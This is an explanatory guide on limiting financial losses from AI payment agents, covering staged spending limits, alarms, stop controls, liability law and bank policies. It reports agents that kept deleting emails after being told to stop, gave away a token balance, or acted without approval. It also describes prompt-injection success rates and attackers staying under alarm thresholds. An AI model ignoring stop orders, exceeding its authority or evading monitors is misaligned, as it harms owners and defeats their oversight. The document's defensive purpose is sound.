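Theft should not be treated the same way. In Anthropic's test, 0.2 per cent of single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. With a maximum loss of $1,500, that gives an expected loss of $3, but only for an attacker who makes one attempt with an attack drawn at random from the test set. Within 15 attempts the success rate was 2 per cent, which gives $30. There is no correct number of attempts to use in this calculation, because the attacker decides how many to make and which attack to repeat.

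The average loss also doesn't show whether the owner could survive the largest one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €50,000 has an expected cost of €50, but losing that much could still close a small company. The owner therefore needs to check both that the maximum loss is bearable and that the expected cost of errors is less than what the agent saves.

The cap matters for errors as well as attacks. Lobstar Wilde gave away its whole token balance without an attacker, and a loss estimate based on the average of its earlier gifts of a few hundred dollars would have been far too low.

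### Raising the limit in stages

An owner can start well below the calculated cap and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. For the invoice agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | Money | Checking | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test money | A simulated account or a test network | Code checks every run | 300 varied runs without a failure, and the payment code refuses every deliberately bad request |
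| Small balance | €500 in a separate account, for invoices up to €100 | A person checks every payment the same day | 100 clean payments |
| Higher limit | €500 a day | A person checks every payment each week | 300 more clean payments |
| Full limit | The cap from the maximum-loss formula | A person checks a random sample each month | None |

A payment counts as clean if a person has checked it against the invoice and the bank's records and found the right amount, the right recipient and no duplicate. A lack of complaints from suppliers isn't enough, because a supplier who was paid too much may keep quiet. The owner should set these conditions in advance, along with the number of test runs.

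Clean payments are weak evidence about the risk of attack, because a dishonest seller can behave well while the limit is €100 and attack once it is higher. So even a thousand clean payments don't justify a limit above the one the formula gives.

After any change of model, instructions, tools or payment code, the agent goes back to test money and then to the small balance, and the count starts again at zero. At 100 invoices a month, the agent needs at least four months to get from the small balance to the full limit, so an owner who adopts every new model may never reach the full limit. The owner can let the old version keep paying invoices while the new one goes through the test stage, but with a hosted model this only works until the provider withdraws the old version.

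### Alarms and the stop control

The maximum loss depends on how quickly somebody notices. The alarms should therefore come from the payment code, the wallet provider or the bank, and go to a phone or an inbox that the agent can't read. A useful set for the invoice agent would be:

| What sets off the alarm | What it may mean | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| The code refuses three payments within an hour | An injection, or an agent stuck in a loop | Freeze spending |
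| The agent spends half the daily cap within ten minutes | A theft in progress | Freeze spending |
| The balance doesn't match the payment records | A stolen key or a missing record | Freeze spending |
| Someone asks for a higher cap, a new payee or a new key | An attempt to loosen the rules | Delay the change and tell the owner |
| The monitoring program stops reporting | A crash, or somebody has switched it off | Freeze spending |

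Refused payments are worth monitoring even though no money leaves, because they show that something is trying to move it. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, says in TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* that he expects a daily report of how many times the firm has had to block an outside agent.

An automatic freeze may stop a clumsy theft within minutes, but an attacker who knows the thresholds can stay below them and take a little less than half the cap in each burst. The owner should therefore still calculate the maximum loss from the time a person needs to notice a theft, and treat the freeze as extra protection.

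The stop control has to act on the wallet or the bank account. A message asking the agent to stop is not enough, as Summer Yue found when her agent went on deleting emails. Pressing the button should do the following, in this order:

1. The wallet or bank refuses all new payments from the agent.
2. Code cancels pending payments where it can, and revokes the agent's keys and token approvals.
3. Code ends the agent's login sessions and changes any password it knew.
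4. Code saves the logs and sends the bank or wallet provider a dated notice that the agent no longer has permission to pay.

Anyone in the company should be able to press the stop button, because a false alarm only delays a few payments, while waiting for the one authorised manager can lose another day's cap. Restarting should require the owner's approval on a device the agent can't use, after somebody has checked that the records match the balance. A quarterly test of the button is also worthwhile to measure how long payments take to stop, since this delay belongs in the formula.

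The dated notice also has a legal purpose. Wells Fargo's terms for online banking, in force since 24 November 2026, require a customer to withdraw an agent's permission, keep proof of the withdrawal and show it on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. The customer is liable until the bank has received notice. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if the agent carries on even though the customer can prove that it received the order to stop. Revoking the agent's access at the bank avoids this situation.

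### Who bears a loss

How much an owner can recover depends first on the method of payment.

| Method | Route to recovery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain transfer | The recipient returns the money, or a service chooses to reimburse, as Bankr promised | Nobody can reverse the transfer |
| Credit card | The issuer refunds an unauthorised charge and may recover it from the merchant | The charge may count as authorised |
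| Consumer debit card or bank transfer | The bank refunds an unauthorised transfer | The same, especially if the customer shared a password |
| Company bank transfer | Mostly what the contract provides | Consumer protection law usually doesn't apply |

In the United States, a consumer who gives proper notice typically loses at most $50 on an unauthorised credit card charge and at most $500 on a debit card charge, as Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains. Card networks often reduce these limits to zero. The issuer can pass the loss to the merchant unless the merchant proves that the cardholder authorised the payment, and there is no accepted way to prove this when an agent makes the purchase. Merchants may respond by blocking agents. The US Federal Trade Commission recommends credit cards for online shopping because of these protections. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots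 can be used by scammers* applies this advice to agents and suggests saving the instructions given to the agent as evidence.

All of these refunds require the payment to be unauthorised, and it is unclear whether a payment by a manipulated agent qualifies. Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that gives the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card or password, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. According to the official commentary, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker this access is fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority given.

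The rule was written for people and organisations, and lawyers could apply it to an injected agent in at least three ways. If the agent is the consumer's tool, the consumer made the transfer and bears the loss. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person who received the password, the consumer is again liable until the bank receives notice. But if the attacker who wrote the injected text initiated the transfer, the consumer never gave that person any access, and the bank should refund the money. The third reading fits the facts of an injection best, but a bank would reply that its systems received a valid login. No reported court decision seems to settle the matter. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

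Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank's record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove this. If an unauthorised payment is made with a lost or stolen card or login, the payer generally bears at most €50 of the loss, but a grossly negligent payer bears all of it. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, and it leaves open whether an instruction such as "pay my bills" includes consent to a fake bill that the agent pays by mistake, and whether giving an agent a password is gross negligence.

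Companies have less protection than consumers in both the US and the EU. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, and the EU directive lets banks and business customers agree to drop several of its protections. For the company with the invoice agent, the contract with its bank probably matters more than either law.

The law gives even less protection to owners of blockchain wallets. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator responsible for Regulation E, proposed to apply the rule to some digital-currency wallets, but withdrew the proposal that May. Even a clear right to a refund would help little if the owner holds the keys, because there is no bank to pay it.

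Because a refund is uncertain, an owner shouldn't subtract it from the maximum loss. American Express is a partial exception, since Kiplinger describes it as the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. Its protection will have conditions, which an owner should read before relying on it.

### Why banks restricted outside agents in autumn 2026

Banks have begun to address authorisation in their contracts. On 22 September 2026, six banks from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand published principles for shopping by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that they complained of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability". They also want policymakers to require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud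 and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

Within weeks, several US banks went much further. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) links this to the launch of Muse, a personal assistant from Meta that customers could give their bank logins. The policies differ:

| Institution | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logging in with a customer's credentials; from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does |
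| Citigroup | No logging in or transacting; the customer is responsible if it happens anyway |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents that try to move money, which happens 10 to 20 times a week |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk; the bank may block particular tools |
| PNC | From December, no transactions unless the bank specifically permits them |

The PNC entry comes from EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*, which also lists warnings from Bank of America, Ally and Citizens. Retailers are taking similar positions. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that Target treats an agent's purchases as authorised by the customer.

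The contract itself is worth reading because it can be stricter than the bank's summary. Wells Fargo's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests through an AI tool "may be treated" as the customer's own. The clause quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) deems them authorised by the customer "without further verification". The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed, "including those you did not want or intend", so the bank has in effect extended its rule for human delegates to software.

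That older clause applies "unless prohibited by applicable law", and the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, doesn't let consumers waive their rights under it. If a customer knowingly gave an agent a password, the new terms may add little to the regulation. Citi's terms look more open to challenge. They make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. If a thief steals a password from an AI company, the customer didn't give it to the thief, so Regulation E would seem to treat the thief's transfers as unauthorised regardless of the contract.

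The evidence of actual harm is modest so far. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, that banks had found unvetted agents in customers' accounts. Mills then told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that most were there because customers had shared their passwords, and that the agents weren't emptying accounts. Some did act without approval, for instance by calling a bank with a complaint the customer knew nothing about.

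Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move savings from a checking account that pays about 0.1 per cent to an account that pays 3.3 per cent or more, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this might cost banks $47 billion a year. Several of the same banks are building their own agents. The security argument holds up whatever the motive, because an agent with the customer's password has all of the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and the bank can't tell it from the customer. In the maximum-loss formula, *D* disappears and *B* becomes everything accessible through the login.

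### What the builders of agents have answered

Companies that build agents have responded partly by asking for less access to accounts. Google has added a read-only feature to Gemini for analysing spending, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November, according to TechRadar. A successful prompt injection can't make a read-only agent pay anyone. Most banks already allow read-only access through services such as Plaid, which pass on account data without giving the agent a password.

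Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol for notifying companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help a bank distinguish agents from people, but the bank might still see only what an agent spent, not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference discussed that gap in November.

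David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, partly sides with the builders. He argues that agents acting for users are not cyberattacks and that banks should support them. In a post that The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reproduces, he cites American Express as a model because Muse users can grant, limit and revoke an agent's access to their accounts there. He calls read-only access a sensible interim step, and full access with a password a different category of risk. The two sides therefore agree on letting agents view accounts and disagree mainly about when agents may make payments.

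US rules on this are unfinished. The CFPB is rewriting its open banking rule, which governs how customers share their account data, after a court blocked enforcement of the 2024 version. The CFPB has yet to settle who counts as a customer's authorised representative, according to National Law Review. The AI AGENT Act, still a bill, would define an agent whose authority is documented, limited and revocable, and direct the standards agency NIST to find ways of verifying it, according to Fortune.

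Until banks offer agents access with its own limits, an owner who wants an agent to pay from a bank account can open a separate account at a bank that lets agents make payments. The account would have its own login and hold only as much money as the owner can afford to lose. A second account under the owner's existing login would not protect the owner's other money, because the agent's password would open both accounts.
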